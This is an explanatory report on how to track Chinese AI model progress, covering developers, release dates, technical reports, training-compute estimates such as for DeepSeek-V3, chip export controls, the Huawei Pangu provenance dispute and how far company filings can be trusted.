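# Chinese-Language Sources and Benchmarks for Tracking Chinese AI Progress

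## What evidence on Chinese AI exists beyond English-language papers?

A large language model is a program that writes text and code, answers questions and, increasingly, carries out long tasks. A developer builds one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program predicts a vast body of text well. The American company OpenAI made the technology widely known with ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese companies hurried to build their own models. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models for anyone to download.

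People outside China who follow Chinese AI models tend to rely on English-language research papers and press. This left them unprepared in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, released its model R1 and the American chip maker Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any US company ever had. DeepSeek had already released a forerunner of R1 on 20 November 2024 and the large model V3 on 26 December, and both appear in the dated list of releases it keeps on its website in English and Chinese (DeepSeek, 2025).

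### Who builds the models

The richest developers are the big internet platforms. Alibaba, which runs online shops and China's leading cloud business, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, released Seed 2.1 on 23 June, as *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026) reported on the Chinese news site DoNews. Seed 2.1 appears to be the company's latest general-purpose model. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, released Hy4 at the start of November. The evidence for that date is a single headline dated 4 November, in a list of older stories beneath Yicai's *火山引擎推出新一代豆包语音合成模型Seed TTS 3.0* (2026), an article about a ByteDance speech model. *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a review of the month by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the search company Baidu also released a new model in November but does not name it.

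The start-ups are smaller but often better known abroad. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and the newest model on its list is V4.1-Flash-1017, dated 17 October 2026. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November; People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the world's largest downloadable model by parameter count. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and released GLM-5.4 the same month. MiniMax released M4 in December. Its founder scored the model 50 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power, according to Chi and Xu's *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

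State firms and laboratories get less attention. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, released Xing4.1-Preview in early December 2026. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory have state backing, and *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, puts state-backed laboratories among the country's frontrunners. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, maintains FlagOS, software that lets developers run their models on 35 AI chips.

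Any list of Chinese AI developers soon becomes incomplete, and someone who followed only the famous laboratories would have missed Xiaomi, best known for phones, and Meituan, a food-delivery company. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared the autumn of 2026 to a world in which Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all start training language models from scratch. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a newsletter on downloadable models, reported that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked first among such models in October, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Meituan's model is LongCat-2.0.

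### Models, versions, services and applications

A model family is a named line, such as Qwen or GLM, and a version is one release within it. The same name can refer to several versions. DeepSeek's list has five entries in the V4 line between April and October 2026, and the names of the last two differ only by a date stamp. Someone who reports that "DeepSeek V4" passed or failed a test has left out an important detail, which is the version they tested.

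A service is the running system through which people reach a model, usually on the developer's own machines. Programmers use it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. An application is the product that an ordinary user opens. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 has all these layers. The release includes Pro and Turbo versions, ByteDance's cloud arm Volcano Engine sells API access, and users reach the models through the Doubao chatbot and the coding tool TRAE. Many other applications run on a model that someone else trained, so the number of applications can grow quickly in a year when few companies train new models. Any official count of services or applications is therefore a poor measure of the number of models.

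Developers also differ in what they release. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. Most Chinese announcements use the phrase "open source", which nearly always means open weights. Developers usually keep the training data and training code private. Licences may also set conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, for example, requires a visible credit in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

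Whether a model's weights are open determines what outsiders can check. If they are, a researcher can count the parameters, run the exact version the developer described and repeat the test a year later. With a closed model, the researcher depends on a service that the developer can alter or switch off. Chinese developers have been unusually willing to release weights, but may become less so for their most capable models. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). An earlier flagship, Qwen 2.5-Max, was also still closed in February 2025, according to MERICS, and Alibaba has promised open releases of the small and medium Qwen4 models, according to TMTPost's Chinese-language launch notice, *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. DeepSeek has published a risk framework with conditions under which it would restrict the release of weights,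 according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

### Where the information appears

The main document for most important models is the technical report, in which the developer describes how it built the model and how the model scored. Developers post many of these reports on arXiv, the free preprint server where AI researchers share their papers. But Moonshot put its Kimi K2 report on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and Xiaomi put its MiMo-V2.6 report in the same online folder as the model's weights.

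That folder is on Hugging Face, an American site that hosts model weights. China restricted access to the site in 2023, according to MERICS, but Chinese developers still publish there because their foreign users are there. The main alternative inside China is ModelScope, which Alibaba set up, and WiseModel is a smaller one. Blankvoort (2025), in *The Chinese-Western divide in AI*, an article for the European Open Source AI Index, found that most major Chinese releases reach Hugging Face, while lesser-known models on the Chinese sites often go unnoticed. The article doesn't count these lesser-known models. If the pattern holds, searching only Hugging Face would find most of the leading open models but miss many of the organisations that can build one.

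Companies announce products on their own websites and through WeChat public accounts, which work like blogs inside the messaging app and which foreign search engines index badly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which approves public generative AI services, posts notices of those that have completed its filing procedure, and provincial offices post local lists. Stock exchanges publish the prospectuses and accounts of companies that sell shares. These may come to include DeepSeek, which had reportedly hired underwriters for a Shanghai listing by September 2026, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*, a weekly digest of Chinese AI news.

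Some evidence comes from accidental traces in public code. In January 2026, an update to DeepSeek's code on GitHub contained the label "MODEL1", which observers took for the architecture of its next flagship. The V4 preview came out on 24 April. Brand and Lambert noted in October that metadata for Kimi K3.1 had begun to appear in public software libraries before Moonshot released the model. Such traces are good evidence that a company is preparing something, but they reveal little else.

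### How much of it is in Chinese

Developers of the leading Chinese AI models publish important information about them in English. Meinhardt and colleagues profiled four model families from 2025: Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. All four came with public technical reports in English. The labs have a reason to write in English, because open publication raises their standing among AI researchers worldwide.

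Peng's digest draws on an automated news feed that collected 204 stories in Chinese and 89 in English during one week of September 2026. For a week over the October national holiday, Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, counted 68 in Chinese and 64 in English. Chinese-language coverage fell by two-thirds and English-language coverage by less than a third. Most likely, the English-language press follows a small number of large events, such as a funding round at DeepSeek, while most Chinese-language stories are routine business news that stops when offices close. The counts include repeated stories, so ten outlets that repeat one press release add ten to the total, and the balance between languages depends partly on which outlets are in the feed.

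Registry notices, local lists and much product news exist only in Chinese. Yicai's one-paragraph item on the speech model Seed TTS 3.0 is typical. It says that the model can speak 17 Chinese dialects and names the applications that already use it. Someone who doesn't read Chinese can study the architecture of DeepSeek's models in detail and still know little about the products Chinese companies released last week.

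### Four facts about a model

"Progress" can refer to whether a model exists, when it became available, what went into it, or what it can do. Good evidence for one of these may not be evidence for another.

A model's existence is the easiest fact to establish. Its date of availability is harder, because a preview can come months before general release. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reported that Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 and general access on 16 November. A five-day gap rarely matters, but DeepSeek released its V4 preview on 24 April 2026 and the general version of V4-Pro on 13 August, 111 days later. Choosing one date over the other can shift an estimate of Chinese developers' lag behind American ones by nearly four months. Trackers could also use the day the weights were released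 for open models, or the day the regulator gave its approval for public services in China.

What went into a model includes its parameters, its training data, the chips and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations the developer used to train it, measured in FLOP. Few developers state the compute, but an outsider can often estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

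A token is a word or a fragment of one. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. The formula uses active parameters because most large Chinese models now have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network runs for any one token. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Alibaba trained the family on about 36 trillion tokens, a figure that People's Daily gives for a Singaporean model built on Qwen. Multiplying six by the active parameters and the tokens gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would make the estimate more than ten times too high.

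Chip counts are a less convenient starting point for estimating training compute. Chi and Xu, who relied on other media reports, wrote that China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion total parameters and about 17 billion active ones, on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Those numbers aren't enough to calculate the compute without the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity it used. Incentives also affect what developers disclose about their hardware. Blankvoort suggested that American sanctions give Chinese companies a motive to hide smuggled chips, whereas China Telecom livestreamed its training system for three days to show more than 8,000 domestic chips at work. If companies have motives both to hide smuggled chips and to publicize domestic ones, public accounts will overstate the share of training done on Chinese chips.

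Evidence of what a model can do comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. How a model compares with its rivals can depend heavily on the benchmark. In Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, at 74.2. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2.

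Leaderboards rank models by benchmark scores or by people's votes. On Chatbot Arena, visitors choose the better of two answers, and the site converts their votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a model that leads another by *d* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. In December 2025, GLM-4.6 led the open models with 1442 points and Kimi-K2-Thinking had 1438, which gave GLM-4.6 an expected win rate of 50.6% between the two. The best American open model had 1368, so GLM-4.6 should have beaten it about 60% of the time.

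The table sets the main sources against the four facts.

| Source | Existence | Availability | What went in | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Yes | Approximate; often days or weeks after launch | Fullest account, but the developer selects | Developer's own scores |
| Weights on Hugging Face or ModelScope | Yes | Date of upload | Size and design, from the files | Outsiders can run tests |
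| Company announcement | Yes | Launch date, sometimes several | A few chosen figures | A few chosen scores |
| Stock-exchange filing | Yes, for main products | Sometimes | Company-wide spending, rarely per model | Little |
| CAC and local lists | Of a service or application | Date of official clearance | No | No |
| Independent test or leaderboard | Yes | No later than the test date | No | Yes, on the tasks it covers |

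Agreement between sources adds little evidence when they share an origin. Xinhua wrote that "relevant tests" showed Qwen4-Max's average cost per task was about 60% lower than its predecessor's, and TMTPost printed the same reduction. Stan traced a 62% drop, from $4.43 to $1.67, to Work360, an internal Alibaba test. All three reports almost certainly rest on one measurement by Alibaba, the model's seller.

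Usage figures measure adoption rather than ability. People's Daily reported that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many models, and that they had led there for 29 weeks in a row. Low prices could explain that lead as easily as high ability. OpenRouter's data also excludes people who use a developer's own app and companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines.

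## What do Chinese technical reports disclose, and can their figures be checked?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) is still the best Chinese technical report to practise checking. It gives the model's size, the number of training tokens, the number of chips, the hours they ran and the cost in dollars, all for one training run. These quantities constrain one another, so an outsider can check whether they are consistent. Reports on newer and larger models tend to omit some of them, usually those about hardware and cost.

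### Checking DeepSeek-V3

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) At six operations per active parameter per token, the training compute was

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This approximation leaves out most of the work of comparing each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. It also leaves out a small extra module used to train V3 to predict more than one token ahead.

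The chips offer a second route to the compute. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips than its H100, in order to comply with American export rules. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. That is about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have sustained an average of

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

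Whether an H800 can do this depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Its peak speed is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. DeepSeek did much of the heavy multiplication in an 8-bit format, FP8, and kept higher precision for sensitive steps. The implied speed is about 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Meta reported 38% to 43% of the 16-bit peak for Llama 3.1 405B, trained on H100s, so DeepSeek's figure looks ordinary, or perhaps low for a company using FP8.

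This check would catch a large error but not a moderate one. Even at the full 8-bit speed, the run would have needed about 460,000 GPU-hours, so a claim of 200,000 would have been impossible. But if DeepSeek had secretly trained on twice as many tokens in the same number of hours, the chips would have run at 35% of their 8-bit peak, which is also believable. The calculation can't be used to distinguish an H800 from an H100 either, because both have the same peak speed in these formats.

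Some figures in the report also agree because one appears to have been calculated from another. DeepSeek wrote that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000 GPU-hours. The total looks like a rounded rate multiplied by the token count rather than a separate measurement.

### The $5.576 million and the $294,000

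DeepSeek's famous cost figure comes from a three-line sum:

| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Post-training is the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The $2 hourly rate per chip is an assumed rental price, although DeepSeek described the cluster as its own. The same run would have cost $2.8 million at $1 an hour and $11.2 million at $4. The reported total works out to about $2,700 for each of the 2,048 chips, a small fraction of the price of an H800.

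DeepSeek stated that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The table also has no line for salaries or for buying data. During post-training, DeepSeek used a technique called distillation to transfer reasoning skills to V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the table has no line for training that model either.

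SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion in total on servers. The estimate is unaudited, but it is compatible with the $5.576 million figure, which covers only the notional rent for one successful training run.

In September 2025, Guo and colleagues published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in Nature. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek reported a smaller figure, $294,000, for the cost of training R1. It counted 101,000 H800 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself, again at $2 an hour. Most of these hours went to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the successful ones.

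R1 was trained from V3's base model, so the $294,000 is on top of V3's training cost, for a total of about $5.9 million. The $294,000 covers only the last few per cent of that total, so it isn't comparable with the full cost of training an American model.

### What newer reports leave out

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives much more detail on engineering than on resources. It describes V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), and the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times the compute of V3. Unlike the V3 report, the V4 report has no section on compute clusters. Its account of the training set-up gives learning rates and batch sizes but no chip count, GPU-hours or cost.

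Outsiders can estimate the missing figures only by making assumptions. For illustration, if DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on H800s at V3's average speed, pre-training would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost $15.7 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The actual cost could be far from this, since nobody outside DeepSeek knows which chips it used.

Judging by the report, Nvidia hardware very probably did at least part of V4's training. DeepSeek describes replacing an Nvidia software library throughout and scheduling work across the processing units of Nvidia chips. It also tested one piece of V4's software on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, but the reported speed-ups were for generating text with the model, so they don't show that Huawei chips trained it.

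Moonshot's reports have changed in a similar direction. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, enough to estimate compute at 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of reader's notes, records that the chips were H800s. Moonshot then built K2.5 by training K2's base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). An estimate based only on those additional tokens would miss half the compute in K2.5, while adding the full totals for K2 and K2.5 would count K2's training twice.

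K3 came out in July 2026. The abstract of the Kimi Team's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, but no training token count, hardware or cost. These are also missing from the specification table on the model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and from two long summaries of the 47-page report, ArXivIQ's *Kimi K3* and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Without the token count, K3's training compute is hard to estimate. It would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on as many tokens as K2 (15.5 trillion), or 2.1 × 10²⁵ on as many as V4-Pro (33 trillion).

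The abstract gives a ratio instead of a total, reporting an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2. This usually means that the new recipe needs 2.5 times less compute to reach the same level in training. Moonshot derived the ratio from its own training experiments, and outsiders would have to train a series of models with both recipes to check it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) overstated the ratio as 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, which is a different and much stranger claim.

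Alibaba discloses a good deal about some models and little about others. Its 2025 Qwen3 report gives model sizes and training token counts but no hardware or cost for the main training run. It gives GPU-hours only for two ways of post-training a small model: 17,920 for reinforcement learning and 1,800 for distillation. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, includes a dated list of models that shows the pattern since then. Versions with a parameter count in the name, such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, have open weights, whereas those with a product label such as Max, Plus or Flash are mostly closed. Alibaba also published a paper on its Qwen3.8-Next architecture in August 2026. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) cites that paper and the configuration file of a released model. None of these sources gives the size of the closed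 Qwen4-Max.

ByteDance publishes model cards for its closed Seed models. Model cards mainly describe what a model can do. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) includes a table of 23 video tests. Seed1.8 beat Google's Gemini-3-Pro on 11 of the 20 that have scores for both models. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) follows the same approach. ByteDance has not published Seed2.0's parameter count, so readers cannot apply the compute formula to it.

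| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Training tokens | Implied pre-training compute | What outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B / 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Training data, cost of experiments |
| Kimi K2 | 1T / 32B | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Training data, number of chips, GPU-hours, cost |
| Qwen3, largest version | 235B / 22B | 36T | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Training data, hardware, total GPU-hours, cost |
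| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T / 49B | 33T | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Training data, training cluster, GPU-hours, cost |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T / 104B | None in abstract or model card | No firm estimate | Training data; also tokens, hardware and cost, on the evidence of the abstract and card |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed weights | No basis for an estimate | No estimate | Weights, and so any direct check of size |
| Seed2.0 | Not published | Not published | No estimate | Weights and all the main inputs |

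The formula covers only pre-training, so it is also becoming a worse guide to total training compute. Post-training took 0.2% of V3's GPU-hours, and the additional training for R1 took about 5% of V3's total. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, then distilled more than ten teachers into one model. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot used nine teachers for K3 and created 51.2 million sandboxes (sealed-off computers in which a model practises tasks) during training and evaluation. Post-training has become a large undertaking, but these counts can't be converted into FLOP.

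Failed stretches of training are missing too. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks for V3. It handled sudden jumps in V4's error by returning to an earlier point and training for a while in a mode that took about 20% longer. DeepSeek called the overall overhead negligible but did not publish how many steps it discarded.

### The settings behind the scores

DeepSeek's V4 report describes its evaluation settings in detail, and these settings greatly affect the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, V4-Pro scored 7.7 without extended reasoning, 34.5 in "High" mode and 37.7 in "Max" mode, with the same weights each time. DeepSeek allowed 8,000 tokens of context in the first mode, 128,000 in the second and 384,000 in the third. In "Max" mode, it also instructed the model to be exhaustive. Anyone quoting a score therefore needs to give the mode as well as the model version.

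Some of the tests are hard to repeat even with the settings. DeepSeek's rating of 3,206 on the programming-contest site Codeforces comes from an internal benchmark of 114 past problems. The company generated 32 solutions to each problem, drew ten at random, put them in a random order and calculated how human contestants with the same record would have ranked. The method is a reasonable way to simulate a contest, but the result isn't an official rating, and DeepSeek's own experts wrote the test cases used for judging. The claim that V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at everyday Chinese writing by 62.7% to 34.1% is also hard to repeat, since the tasks are the company's own.

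Comparisons with rivals also have gaps, which may reflect problems with the rivals' services during testing. DeepSeek left some scores blank for Moonshot's K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 because their services were overloaded, and it dropped OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the million-token tests after many requests failed.

Readers can sometimes catch a mistake by comparing a report's text with its tables, without running any tests. DeepSeek wrote in the V4 report that V4-Pro marginally outperformed Kimi and GLM on three knowledge tests, including the science test GPQA. The claim is wrong for GPQA, though the difference is trivial, since the results table lists 90.5 for Kimi K2.6 and 90.1 for V4-Pro.

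DeepSeek also judged in the report that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the best American models by about three to six months. This is more credible than a claim to lead, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own lag. But the judgement covers only reasoning tests in the spring of 2026, and outside testers may get different scores.

### Chips and experiments outside the report

Readers can misjudge what a model took to build even if every figure in its report is accurate. The published run is usually the one that worked, and it follows smaller runs that test a design or a mixture of data, many of which fail. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than on the final training of released models. If Chinese laboratories are similar, the compute in their reports is a minor part of what they use.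 DeepSeek said that its $5.576 million cost figure for V3 excluded earlier experiments, but many people who repeated the figure left that out.

US export controls give Chinese developers a motive to hide chips. The United States barred sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China in October 2022 and extended the ban to the H800 a year later. Chinese companies could lawfully keep chips they had already bought. In the supplementary material to the Nature paper, DeepSeek disclosed that it owned A100s and had used them in preparatory work with smaller models, a fact missing from the account of R1's 512 H800s. In June 2025, an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The V3 calculation can't settle this dispute because, as explained earlier, the result would be the same for either chip.

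Rented chips are harder to track than purchased ones. Until a US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, Chinese laboratories could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Overseas access seems to have been important. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all overseas access.

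The rule gives laboratories more reason to withhold hardware details, because naming a foreign cluster in a technical report could now draw attention to a supplier without a licence. The rule cannot explain the lack of hardware details in the V4 report, which DeepSeek published months earlier. Companies also have other reasons to keep their clusters private, such as hiding their capacity from competitors, so a missing chip count is weak evidence of smuggling. Still, reports from 2027 onwards will probably be a poor source on how far Chinese developers depend on Nvidia.

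### Where a model came from: Huawei's Pangu

The compute formula also assumes that the developer trained the model from scratch, which has been disputed for one prominent model. On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which has 72 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and presented it as a model trained on its own Ascend chips. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub alleging that Huawei had derived Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

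HonestAGI fingerprinted each model by measuring how widely the numbers in its attention matrices were spread at each layer. It then compared the fingerprints of different models. Pangu's and Qwen's had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. The group concluded that Huawei had copied Qwen's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts design and continued training, a procedure known as upcycling. Critics also pointed to Alibaba copyright notices in Pangu's code.

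Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July, saying that it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model and that the team had made its own innovations in architecture. It acknowledged that some components used other developers' open-source code, and said it had followed the licences and kept the copyright notices. Reusing code is enough to explain the notices, since the practice is common and doesn't involve copying weights.

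The correlation of 0.927 is harder to interpret, because it is striking only if unrelated models score much lower. Someone who appeared to speak for the Pangu team replied on GitHub that the same method gave scores above 0.8 for other pairs, such as Qwen paired with a model from the start-up Baichuan. If so, the fingerprint partly reflects features that many language models share. A day after Huawei's denial, an anonymous person claiming to work at the lab posted a letter alleging that colleagues had repackaged Qwen models. Huawei has not published the training logs that could confirm or refute this. I think the resemblance is real, but copying has not been proven.

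If the allegation had been true, an estimate of Pangu's training compute based on Huawei's parameter and token counts would have been much too low, even if those counts were correct, because it would have left out the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 14-billion-parameter version.

### What open weights confirm

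The Pangu dispute was possible at all only because Huawei had released the weights. Other claims are far easier to check from the files, above all a model's size. V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 384 specialised sub-networks called experts, and each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers. Multiplying these together gives

61 × 384 × 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 1.55 trillion

The experts account for nearly all of the reported 1.6 trillion parameters, and the attention layers and other parts make up the rest. The GitHub project *Kimi K3* reconstructs K3's design from Moonshot's report and gets 2.778 trillion parameters, compared with the reported 2.78 trillion, and 104.1 billion active parameters, compared with the reported 104.2 billion.

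Active parameter counts are worth checking because guesses can be badly wrong. Before Moonshot released K3's weights, one estimate put its active parameters at 50 billion, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The actual count is 104 billion, which about doubles any estimate of training compute based on the earlier figure.

Released weights come with a configuration file that describes the model's architecture. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how models retrieve information from long texts, used K3's file to count 69 layers with a form of attention that needs less compute and 24 with full attention. The model card lists the same split. Another developer had previewed a flagship model with 2.4 trillion parameters that month, but the study could record only that its layout was undisclosed.

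Outsiders can also examine and change how an open model behaves. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes an attempt to change the behavior of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by intervening in its internal calculations, which no company's ordinary chat service allows. Tests of open models show that size is only a rough guide to ability. In *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial exams, scores across nine open models rose with total parameters (a correlation of 0.82), but Kimi K3.1 Pro beat K3 by 3.5 points with the same number of parameters because of differences in post-training.

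The files contain no record of which chips produced them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the V4 models on a Huawei Ascend system, which shows that the weights work on Huawei hardware but not which hardware DeepSeek first trained them on. Nvidia lists its Blackwell chips as supported hardware for K3 because it wants customers to run the model on them, so the listing is not evidence of which chips K3 was trained on.

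Outsiders can't learn a model's cost or training data from its weights, except perhaps for fragments of the data that the model has memorised. Moonshot described how it collected K3's data but did not release the datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. It did release more software than most. In *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the report, Diogenes found six engineering projects under permissive licences and a stricter licence on the weights. The notes label each statement as coming from the report, a live page or Diogenes's own inference, a practice worth copying. To verify how a model was made, outsiders would also need the data and the training record. Some small projects aim to provide these, such as *OPEN-1B* (2026), whose subtitle promises a fully auditable training run, but none of the large Chinese models discussed here comes close.

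Outsiders can check a closed model only by testing its behaviour. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tested Qwen4-Max through OpenRouter, with the provider fixed to Alibaba so that no other company's copy could serve the requests. Qwen4-Max had the highest accuracy of 36 models on two mathematics tests, but the researchers excluded it from their main comparisons because they had no access to its weights. *EA-Bench* (2026) also includes results for ByteDance's closed Seed 2.1 Pro. Such tests need a date as well as a model name because the weights behind a service can change while its name stays the same, as *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) warns.

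## How much weight can company announcements and stock-exchange filings carry?

When outsiders can't check a company's figure, they can consider what the company and its directors would risk by publishing a false one. Other things being equal, a prospectus deserves more trust than a start-up's launch post, because a director who approves a false prospectus risks prison, while a start-up that exaggerates in a launch post risks some embarrassment.

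| Statement | Likely cost of a false one | Good evidence for | Poor evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post or press event | Embarrassment, if somebody checks | The model's existence | How good the model is |
| Product or price page | Complaints, refunds and lost customers | What is on sale and at what price | Number of buyers, quality |
| Half-year or annual results | Regulatory penalties, lawsuits, a lower share price | Revenue and total spending | Spending on any one model |
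| Listing prospectus | Damages and criminal charges against individuals | The same, plus definitions, lawsuits and risks | Benchmark claims |

Under Hong Kong law, investors who lose money because of an untrue statement in a prospectus can sue the people who authorised the prospectus. Those people have also committed a crime unless they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The banks that sponsor a listing must investigate the company too. In 2025, Disney and other film studios sued MiniMax over its video generator, Hailuo AI. According to MiniMax's draft prospectus from that December, the sponsors interviewed the company's American lawyers and examined six months of Hailuo's user data before accepting the directors' view that the suit posed little danger.

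Outside auditors check annual accounts, but they did not audit the half-year results of Z.ai and MiniMax. Even audited results come with pages of commentary that no auditor has verified. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), Z.ai put its long-term market at about $30 trillion, which it called a rough estimate. It also claimed to have beaten American models on a cybersecurity test, and acknowledged elsewhere that "Benchmark scores are reported by us". Before its listing, Z.ai told prospective investors that GLM-4.5 ranked third in the world across twelve benchmarks. That ranking could be accurate and still depend on which twelve the company chose. Readers should therefore judge each statement separately rather than trust a whole document because of its legal status.

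Prices are easier to check, because anyone can try to buy the product. Z.ai reported that its average API price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, and outsiders could compare that claim with saved copies of its price page. But a higher price shows only that demand was strong relative to supply. Z.ai had been reporting a shortage of computing power since February, so the increase isn't clear evidence of a better model.

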